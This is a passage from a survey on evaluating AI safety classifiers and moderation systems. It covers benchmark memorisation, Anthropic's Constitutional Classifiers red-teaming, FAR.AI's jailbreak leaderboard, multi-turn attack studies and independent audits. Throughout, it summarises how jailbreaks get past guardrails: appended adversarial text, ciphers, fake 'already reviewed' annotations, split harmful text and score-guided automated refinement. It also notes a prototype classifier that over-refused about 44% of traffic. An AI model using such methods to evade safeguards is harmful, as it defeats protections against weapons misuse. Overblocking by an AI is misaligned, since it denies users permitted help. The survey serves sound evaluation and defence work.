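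Young also proposes judging guardrails mainly by how little their performance drops on new prompts, and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best on this measure. That model caught about half the harmful prompts in both sets, but correctly passed only 66% of the harmless ones. A classifier that flagged half of all prompts at random would also show no drop, so the size of the drop is useful only alongside recall and the false-positive rate.

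*GuardNet* (2026) makes a stronger claim of memorisation on weaker evidence. It reports that a widely used detector scored an F1 of 1.000 on a set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JailbreakBench prompts. But the detector is designed to spot prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a system's instructions. A plain harmful request need not contain any, so the zero may not be due to memorisation. *GuardNet* also treats the JailbreakBench prompts as unseen, while Young counts them as public. Whether a prompt is new to a model depends on when the model was trained and on what data.

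Young also found that ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy varied from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on which of seven instruction templates surrounded the same prompts, so a team has to keep the template fixed between versions. The study also found that two models answered the harmful request instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. The suite should record such outputs as a separate kind of failure.

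### Platform rules and specialist subjects

Guardrails also do badly when the rules are unfamiliar. The games platform Roblox bans things that many other services allow, such as directing users to other sites. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobloxGuard-Eval, a suite of 2,872 prompts and answers that Roblox's policy experts labelled. Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 3.5% on it, WildGuard 15.1%, GPT-4o 66.3% and Roblox's own guardrail 79.6%.

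Roblox's model had an advantage because its training data included artificial examples generated from Roblox's policy. Without them, its F1 on the Roblox suite fell to 20.3%, while on Aegis 1.0, a public suite, it lost only 2.5 points. The rest of its training data came from three public collections, including Aegis, and Roblox also used the test sets from all three for evaluation. A model can therefore do well on a public suite because it trained on similar items, even if it hasn't memorised any from the suite itself.

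RobloxGuard-Eval is much less informative about rare violations because eight of its 22 violation categories contain eight examples or fewer. A classifier that catches all five scam examples could still miss up to 45% of similar scams, at the 95% confidence level.

Several 2026 suites cover subjects that earlier ones left out. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,275 expert-annotated examples from finance, medicine and law. One example is a request for ways to obscure "haircuts" in asset valuations, which looks harmless unless the reader knows that a haircut is a reduction for risk. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides 32,460 human-labelled samples in 15 categories, and finds that a single model has difficulty drawing the different boundaries these categories need. *TRACE* (2026) covers the model's written reasoning as well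 as prompts and final answers, and tests whether the guardrail identifies the passage that makes a text unsafe.

### Stored attacks and the severity of the rule

POLY-GUARD includes attacks as well as ordinary cases. Kang and colleagues took unsafe examples that five leading guardrails all caught, appended text meant to mislead them, and refined that text with automated methods. The average attack success rate, meaning the share of these examples that a guardrail then missed, was 19.8% for WildGuard and 92.8% for the larger Granite Guardian. The other three guardrails averaged between 64% and 78%.

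Attacks succeeded less often in cases about practices the EU AI Act prohibits than in cases about risks it regulates less strictly. WildGuard let through almost none of the cases about prohibited practices. Kang and colleagues suggest that serious violations have clearer boundaries and that developers train guardrails less on the others. Their comparison covers only this part of the suite and ranks severity by legal status, so it doesn't show that guardrails are more reliable against the most dangerous requests in general.

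These attacks stop changing once the suite stores them. A developer can train on them and bring their success rate close to zero, as Wang and colleagues nearly did with 300 failures, but an attacker who adapts to the new version still evades the classifier.

### Images and hash matching

Image suites can follow the same scheme. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) turns the published rules of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok on nudity, dangerous behaviour and injury, including their exceptions, into combinations of image and text, so that the context can change the correct decision.

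A robustness test would apply changes that should not affect the label, such as cropping, compression or a screenshot border, to both violating and acceptable images. It should record the classifier's score as well as the final label, because a falling score can give early warning before the label changes. At Bluesky's self-harm threshold of 0.96, for example, a drop from 0.99 to 0.97 leaves the label in place, but a further drop to 0.95 removes it.

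Perceptual hash matching, a common way to find copies of known images, needs a different test. The software converts each image to a short string of bits, so that similar images get similar strings, and reports a match when two strings differ by no more than a set number of bits. The test suite needs altered copies that should match and near-copies that should not. Meta gives the example of a false health headline that becomes true when two words are changed.

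The test suite also needs many unrelated images, because a longer list of known images produces more false matches. If the bits of a 64-bit hash were independent coin tosses, two unrelated images would differ in ten bits or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons. At that threshold, each innocent upload checked against a list of a million known images would have a 1% chance of a false match. A test of 1,000 innocent images against a list of 100 makes only 100,000 comparisons and would almost certainly find no false match. Real hash bits are not independent, so the actual rate can be considerably higher, and the team has to test against the full list.

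### Holding back and renewing test items

Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a particular weakness is absent. The tests can catch a regression or confirm that a known gap has closed. But a good result doesn't show that the classifier resists attacks outside the suite, and it becomes weaker evidence once developers can train on the test items.

Public suites also stay in use for years. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) evaluates a new guardrail on test sets including several from 2023 and 2024. Other suites have become so easy that they no longer separate good models from mediocre ones. In Roblox's comparison, all seven models scored between 97% and 100% on SimpleSafetyTest.

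A team can detect memorisation by keeping part of a suite private. It could write 1,000 cases at once, publish a random half and withhold the rest. Random selection makes the two halves about equally difficult, unlike Young's two sets. At an accuracy of around 80%, chance alone produces a gap of more than five percentage points only about one time in twenty, so a gap that large in favour of the public half suggests that the developer trained on it. Equal scores do not show that a classifier can handle a new style, because both halves share the same style.

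New styles have to come from outside the suite, such as from successful appeals, user reports and attacks that worked on the live system. Whenever the team adds such cases, it should also run the old version of the classifier on them. Otherwise, a lower score may only mean the suite has become harder.

Reusing even private test items to choose between versions can inflate the chosen version's score. Suppose a team tests 20 candidate versions on the same 500 private violating cases and releases the one with the highest score. If every candidate has a true recall of 90% and their errors are independent, the released version will score about 92.5% on average, by chance. A second private set, used once on the chosen version, gives an estimate without this bias.

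## Tests by attackers who adapt

In an adaptive test, the tester sees how the system responds to one attack before choosing the next, instead of running a stored suite. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) came to favour such tests after its own experiments with AI agents. It concluded that red teaming (permitted attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses) can reveal new weaknesses even in a system that resists every known attack.

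*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats safety on plain prompts and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties, because two systems with similar scores on one can differ widely on the other. Its predecessor ran each harmful prompt as written and then with known jailbreak techniques applied. This is harder than a plain test suite, but the techniques are still fixed before the test begins.

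The designer of an adaptive test must decide what the attacker can see and use (access), how many tries or hours the attacker gets (budget), which harmful requests to include (target behaviours), how many of those requests an attack must get answered to count as successful (the success rule), and who or what judges the answers (the grader). Changing any one of these can turn a pass into a failure.

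The number of attempts an attacker can make has the most visible effect on whether an attack succeeds. The security company Gray Swan AI organised a contest, hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, in which people attacked 22 models working as agents in 44 scenarios. The Decoder reports that 12.7% of attacks succeeded on average, yet every agent failed at least once in every category. In a later Gray Swan contest, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and Dziemian (2026) reports that every model was broken. Both contests tested agents rather than moderation classifiers, but repeated attempts raise the chance of a success against either. Not all developers report this effect. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents on prompt injection and found that Anthropic gives success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gives a single score for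 GPT-5.5.

An attacker who can see the classifier's score learns more from each try than one who sees only refusals, because the score shows whether a change helped even when the system still blocks the request.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety classifiers that Anthropic developed to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Training starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals.

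A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers on all of these topics. The researchers create more examples by translating and rewording these and applying known jailbreak techniques. They also use a model to generate new attacks, and add harmless text to limit false positives. They then train two language models on this data. One classifies the request. The other processes the answer as the chatbot produces it. After every token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

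Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype defence, and about 183 actively took part. They were given a description of the defence and offered bounties of up to $15,000 for getting the model to answer ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), but warn that this may be too high because it relies partly on what participants reported. None of the 113 reports submitted contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

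The researchers counted a jailbreak as successful only if it got answers to all or nearly all the questions, because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. When the researchers required half the detail of an unguarded answer, nine reports had answers to more than six questions, so a rule of seven out of ten would have counted nine successful jailbreaks instead of none. When they required full detail, no report had answers to more than five. The choice of questions also affected the results, since the hardest was answered in only 4 reports and the easiest in over 30.

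Participants also adapted to the grader. A language model scored each answer by looking for expected technical points. In many of the best-scoring reports, participants had softened the question until it was nearly harmless or drawn out very long answers that earned points through length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attackers targeted the weakest component, which was the scoring rather than the classifier. Some of the nine near-successes would therefore have been of little use to anyone building a weapon.

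The prototype was far too strict to deploy, since it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. The researchers then trained a version that needed less compute and blocked only chemical-weapons content. They tested it on stored attacks, including 5,681 that used techniques absent from its training data. The chatbot blocked 14% of attacks on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations (about 19 conversations), and compute rose by 23.7%.

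The version that held out for thousands of hours refused almost half of all traffic. The version with few refusals was tested only on stored attacks, so the paper does not show that it would hold out as long. Anthropic later opened a public challenge, and some participants succeeded.

### The 2026 successor and its costs

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four systems that had much lower refusal rates. They set eight questions for each system and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer at least six in half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

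| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty programme | Added compute (last generation = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

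The people who found the four universal jailbreaks against the last generation reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Nobody broke the 2025 prototype in more than 3,000 hours, but much of the difference may come from how many harmless requests the prototype refused.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four. The final version had the fewest vulnerabilities per attempt, but the counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If it were as vulnerable as the previous generation, it would still have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two combined about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between rounds.

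Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the cascade, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The savings in compute are much better established. The final version adds 3.5% as much compute as the last generation did. If the last generation added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the chatbot. The refusal rate improved less than the usual comparison of 0.38% with 0.05% suggests, because the last-generation system in the 2026 tests refused only 0.073% of traffic. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

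### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Anthropic's tests compare its own systems with each other. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that the field has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, tried to supply such a method in July 2026 by running the same attacks on models from four developers.

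For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500. The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

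The researchers tested in stages because trying every combination on every request would have cost too much. They first tried each combination on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on all 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

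| Model | Random combinations that were universal (of 1,000) | Expert combinations that were universal (of 500) | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The expert's skill made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. The expert had not tuned the combinations to any particular model.

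FAR.AI's success rule is looser than Anthropic's. Six questions out of eight is 75%, so every high-risk vulnerability in Cunningham and colleagues' tests would meet FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak. The last generation would then have 13 universal jailbreaks instead of 4, and the final version would have one instead of none. (The graders differ as well, so the counts are still not strictly comparable.)

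The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that widely known techniques, even in combination, do not easily break these models. They are weaker evidence that the models would withstand a determined attacker, because FAR.AI's attacks did not adapt to their targets. Timm and colleagues left out methods that refine an attack against the live model because of their cost, but acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. Fable 5's safeguards had already been bypassed in June 2026.

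The leaderboard also counts only successful attacks, so a model that refused every request would rank first. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, before Anthropic loosened its biology classifier, so the biology result may not hold for the current version.

Grading errors also affect the counts. An attack counted as a success only if three automated evaluators agreed that the answer complied with the request, was relevant and contained enough of the expected harmful content. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, this procedure wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. Timm and colleagues argue that the misses do not change the comparison between models, which is plausible given the size of the gaps.

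The misses matter more for the biology results, where the evaluators overlooked a third of real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only 67% and could never count as universal. They can't be spread quite that evenly, because ten of the expert's combinations counted as universal in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, the finding that Grok 4.5 has no universal jailbreaks in biology is much less certain than its high counts in other areas.

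FAR.AI based its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on the same techniques. A model fails the standard if any known or easily discovered combination of those techniques reliably gets it to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues present the standard as a minimum, so a model that meets it may still be insecure. A model that fails is open to attacks that other developers already block with publicly described methods, such as screening requests, the model's reasoning and its answers separately.

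### What the prices measure

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each comes to about $3,700. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the total was about $5,000.

That division is impossible when the search finds nothing, so the estimate for the other two models is a statistical bound. The search found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations, so by the rule of three, the true share of combinations that work is probably below 0.3%. A random searcher would then need to try at least 333 combinations on average, which FAR.AI converts into a cost of $14,200. The cost is higher if the true share is lower, and if none of the possible combinations works, the search will never succeed, however much the attacker spends.

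The bound applies only to the average cost of this kind of search. The same $14,200 appears for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where the random search also found nothing. That figure reflects how long FAR.AI searched, so it cannot show which of two models that the search failed to break is stronger.

Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost more realistically, by assuming an attacker who checks each combination on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first that proves reliable. They corrected for combinations that are minor variations on one another. The median cost across the five domains was $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the quick check would pay $925 and about $3,300, respectively.

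The ranking stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried, but the size of the gap changed. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a more than hundredfold spread in prices. Dividing $14,200 by $58 gives about 245, but that compares a bound from one method with an average from another. Using the median of $164 instead of $58 gives about 87. The announcement also lists a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, apparently a simple average, while the more realistic method gives $206. All of these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

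### One message or a conversation

Rankings are less stable when the test allows a conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models for Cisco. They first sent each model 2,006 single prompts, then used attacks spread over several messages, which let the attacker react to the model's replies. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on seven of the models. The single-prompt figures for the two Nova models are calculated from the differences that Conley and Chang published.

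| Model | Single prompt | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |

GPT-5.4 was among the best models on single prompts but ranked tenth of 15 in conversations. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest failure rate on single prompts but the lowest in conversations. A buyer who looked at only one of the two results could easily pick the wrong model. A setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Switching on reasoning, which lets Grok 4.1 Fast work through a request before it answers, halved its failure rate in conversations.

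Cisco sells security products and stands to gain if customers distrust the protection built into models, which is a reason to check its method. All three Nova models did better against attackers who could send several messages than against those who could send only one. But an attacker who can send several messages can always stop after one, so the extra messages cannot reduce success if the requests and opening messages are the same. The two tests must have differed in other ways, probably in the requests or the style of attack. The gaps in the table are therefore a weak measure of the effect of a longer conversation, because they also include those differences.

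The unit of counting matters here too, because Conley and Chang report the share of attacks that succeeded, and conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks. For Claude Opus 4.5, 11% of attacks succeeded, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be anywhere from 11% to about half, depending on how the successes cluster. Despite these objections, the results still support the broad conclusion that the design of the test changes the ranking, but they don't establish that adaptation alone raised GPT-5.4's failure rate ninefold.

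### The classifier and the system around it

Conley and Chang tested models without the filters and instructions that a finished product adds. Chang says in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it" and that the underlying model sets the floor for any product built on it.

Anthropic's results suggest that the underlying model can matter much less than this implies. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the prompts from their red-teaming programme with different layers of protection switched on. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. The researchers attributed this low figure to participants having changed the meaning of their questions. Safety training reduced the rate to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%, so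 a test of the model alone would have missed nearly all of the protection.

FAR.AI's tests have the opposite limitation. FAR.AI attacked each model through the developer's public interface, with whatever defences the developer had placed there. This is the right way to measure what an attacker would face, but it cannot show whether the model's training or a separate classifier stopped an attack, or what would happen if the developer changed either one.

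Researchers can compare classifiers by replaying stored attacks and recording only whether each classifier flags them. Cunningham and colleagues did this with about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, and roughly 1.4% got past their best linear probe. They counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point in the answer, and acknowledge that this may understate the attackers' success. In a live system, the user may already have read the harmful part before the classifier flags it.

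The 2025 red teaming exposed an example of this gap. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers. A fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. A test that replayed the attack against the classifier alone would have recorded a successful defence.

Some successful attacks also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks that had beaten the earlier classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. FAR.AI's evaluators checked that answers were specific and on topic, but not that they were correct, so the 448 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 may differ widely in how much they would help an attacker. Timm and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss of accuracy,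 citing newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

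## Independent measurement of live moderation systems

An outside auditor's conclusions depend on how much of a moderation system the auditor can see. FAR.AI, for example, could use only the public interface, so it could not tell which layer of defence had stopped its attacks. Auditors work with four main levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can find out | What stays hidden |
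|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the system blocks an input the auditor sends | Which kinds of content the system misses or wrongly blocks | How close each decision was |
| Queries with scores | The classifier's score for each input as well | Whether another threshold would help, and how much a single word changes the score | How the operator uses the scores on real content |
| Internal logs and labels | Real content, and what the system and its reviewers did with it | How much violating content stays up, how much acceptable content comes down, and how long review takes | Why the classifier gave a particular score |
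| Model weights | The classifier itself, running on the auditor's own computers | Which internal signals drive a decision, and how one fixed version handles any number of tests | The live thresholds, rules, traffic and reviewers |

A higher level of access does not necessarily reveal everything a lower one does. An auditor with the model's weights can run millions of tests but will not learn from them that the review queue is a week behind. The Bluesky study combined two levels of access, using public labels to see what Bluesky had done with each post and queries to Hive to get the scores. The researchers needed both to distinguish images that scored just below a threshold from images that no rule covered.

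### Five commercial moderation services

Many websites use another company's classifier instead of building one. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five such services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service, and Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024 and received scores for them.

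The texts came from four existing labelled research datasets. The hate in Civil Comments (longer comments) and HateXplain (short texts) is mostly explicit. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which demeans a group through stereotypes or insinuation without using a slur. Part of ToxiGen is machine-written. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of harmless texts the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts it missed.

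| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

The services missed 2% to 28% of the hateful texts in the two explicit hate speech collections and 22% to 75% in the two implicit ones. Google's miss rates were low because it flagged a large share of all texts, including harmless ones. Of 200 hateful and 200 harmless ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, it flagged 385, including at least 185 harmless ones.

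The table's 33% miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably wrong, because the accuracy and F1 score published beside it both imply about 54%. If the rate was 54%, OpenAI missed about as much of ToxiGen as Amazon did.

The collections are also about half hateful, unlike ordinary websites, and this affects the ranking. On Civil Comments, Amazon had the highest accuracy, 92%, and Perspective came second with 88%. But on a site where 1% of comments are hateful, the same error rates would give Amazon a precision of 11% and Perspective 19%. A site that removes comments automatically might reasonably prefer Perspective.

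Hartmann and colleagues used the services' scores to distinguish badly placed thresholds from weak classifiers. They calculated each service's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83 even though it missed three-quarters of the hateful texts, so a lower threshold would have caught many more, with some additional false positives. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, so no threshold could have separated hateful from harmless texts well.

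Hartmann and colleagues' scoring method may exaggerate over-blocking. Each service returns scores for several categories of harmful text, and these categories do not match the collections' definitions of hate. Hartmann and colleagues chose the categories that fitted best and used the highest score among them. If a service had five relevant categories, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 23% of harmless texts would trigger at least one.

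The second experiment avoided this problem and needed no labels for the comparison itself. In about 35,000 sentences that named a minority group, the researchers replaced the name with that of the corresponding majority group, changing nothing else. On average, "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to move a sentence from 0.5 past a threshold of 0.7. The broader term "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. The swaps affected OpenAI's service least. Terms for Latino people usually lowered the score slightly, perhaps because the training data contained few hateful examples about them. An auditor who saw only the final decisions would have missed any shift that did not cross the threshold.

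To find out which words caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues hid words in different combinations and recorded how the scores changed. The analysis took more than a million queries, and two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective and Microsoft. With the models' weights, they could have run it without rate limits or charges. Of the 50 words or groups of similar words that contributed most to Google's false positives, 26 named a group of people. Cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful texts get through.

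The researchers also read about 2,000 of the errors. Much of the wrongly blocked content consisted of neutral statements about a group, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate). Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses they categorized, depending on the service.

These findings describe the services as they were in mid-2024. Hartmann and colleagues ran the first two experiments twice, about three months apart, with consistent results. But three of the five services published no date for their model, so a customer in 2026 cannot tell from their documentation whether the findings still apply, and finding out requires running the audit again.

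### Enforcement on a platform

A website that rents a classifier can have a different error rate from the classifier itself, because each website sets its own threshold and decides which cases a person reviews. Measuring a website's enforcement requires real posts and a record of what happened to them.

Deletion makes independent measurement difficult, because a platform that removes a post usually removes the evidence too. An auditor can collect posts as they appear and check later which have gone, but users also delete their own posts. Suppose 8% of the violating posts in a sample and 6% of the acceptable ones have disappeared after a month. If users delete both kinds equally often and the platform rarely removes acceptable posts, the platform may have removed only about 2% of the violating posts. Outsiders could measure Bluesky's enforcement directly because its public log avoids this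 guesswork for labelled posts.

The auditor then needs a correct label to compare with the platform's decision. The Bluesky recall figure of 22% depends on the 27 posts that the researchers judged harmful in their sample of 1,000. If they misjudged 1% of the harmless posts as harmful, about 10 of the 27 were mistakes, and recall would be about 35%, assuming that the six posts Bluesky had labelled were truly harmful. When violations are rare, even a careful human auditor's false positives can distort the result, as a classifier's do.

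A second classifier cannot replace human judgement. Many of the top-scoring tweets in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* were not hate speech, so an auditor who treated such scores as correct would mistake bad language for hate speech and wrongly accuse the platform of leaving it up.

Agreement among human annotators does not guarantee a correct label either. Hartmann and colleagues used only texts whose label at least three annotators had agreed on. When they reread a sample of the errors, applying their own broad definition of hate speech, they judged 7% to 12% of the supposed misses not hateful and 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives hateful, depending on the service. For an audit of enforcement, the fairer reference is the platform's written rule, applied by people who can see the whole conversation. An auditor who thinks the rule is too narrow can argue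 that separately, without counting posts the rule permits as classifier errors.

### Government tests with inside access

Outsiders can see even less of how safety classifiers behave, because chatbot conversations are private. The most detailed public account of an outside test with deeper access is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Before release, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each attacked several versions of Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and testing continued afterwards.

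Their testers found that false annotations, such as a claim that a person had already reviewed the content, could fool early classifiers. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers and character substitutions, and split harmful text into pieces that looked innocent in a longer context. One universal jailbreak encoded whole exchanges so that the usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. The testers also built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

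The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is much shorter than Anthropic's account. It confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but reports no findings of its own. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the two companies gave government researchers access to models, classifiers and training data. Anthropic's account is good evidence that these weaknesses existed, but it gives no success rates, hours or numbers of attempts, which makes it hard to judge how difficult they were to find.

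Some of this work required more than query access. The institutes attacked prototypes that Anthropic had not released, and they had versions of the models without safeguards. A tester who runs an attack on versions with and without safeguards can learn whether the classifier or the model stopped it, and how much dangerous detail the attack loses in getting past the safeguards. Anthropic also shared its lists of prohibited requests and known vulnerabilities, so testers could start from the weak points.

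For the other findings, deep access may only have saved time. Attackers in Anthropic's own red teaming also scattered harmful requests across innocuous text, and a tester needs only a text box to try a false annotation. Anthropic does not state which findings depended on which kind of access.

Live classifier scores probably helped testers most when they refined attacks automatically. Suppose ten small changes together get a request past a classifier, each lowers the score a little, and one candidate change in ten is useful. A tester who sees the score can test changes one at a time and find ten useful ones in about 100 tries. Without the score, the tester sees only "blocked" until all ten are in place, and ten changes picked at random will all be useful about once in ten billion attempts. Real attackers do not pick at random, so the true gap is much smaller. Still, a bypass found with scores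 and internal documents may take an ordinary attacker far more effort to find, so its discovery alone does not show that the public system is easy to break.

### What makes an auditor independent

Hartmann and colleagues had little access but complete freedom to publish. The government institutes had deep access, but most of what the public knows about their findings comes from the company they tested.

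In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems, published AEF-1, a standard for such work. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members include the research organisations METR, RAND and Transluce, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's minimum conditions. The evaluator needs at least open-ended query access, and ideally access to the model's internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

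By that summary, the audit of the five moderation services met the minimum for access and easily met the condition on control. It was weakest on computing resources, because some of the audited companies charged the researchers for each query, and the cost limited their samples.

Funding creates a more obvious dependence, which evaluators have handled in different ways. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free access and usage credits from developers. FAR.AI caps its revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of the total, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. Such a cap lets an evaluator survive the loss of any one of these clients. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, sometimes charges companies for its costs. It discloses this so that readers can judge the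 influence for themselves, and it refuses any payment that depends on the results.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, started through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This would stop a company from punishing a critical evaluator by withdrawing the evaluator's fee. It would protect evaluators less when their findings embarrass the whole industry, unless someone outside the industry decided how to spend the money.

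An auditor, unlike a private adviser, controls what is published. METR made this point about its early work on GPT-4 and Claude in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and no formal expectation that its results would affect release decisions, so it asked people not to call the work an audit. SecureBio now shows developers its reports before publication and lets them mark confidential business information, but does not let them remove unfavourable results. Such promises depend on the contract, and Transluce concedes in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that an agreement made in exchange for privileged access may prevent it from following its own rules.

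The choice of tests can matter as much as money or publication. Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". For Perspective, Jigsaw reported AUC values of 0.97 to 0.99 on its own held-out data. Hartmann and colleagues got 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw also published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the three collections from elsewhere, so Jigsaw's figures were accurate for the kind of text it had chosen but did not hold for the other collections.

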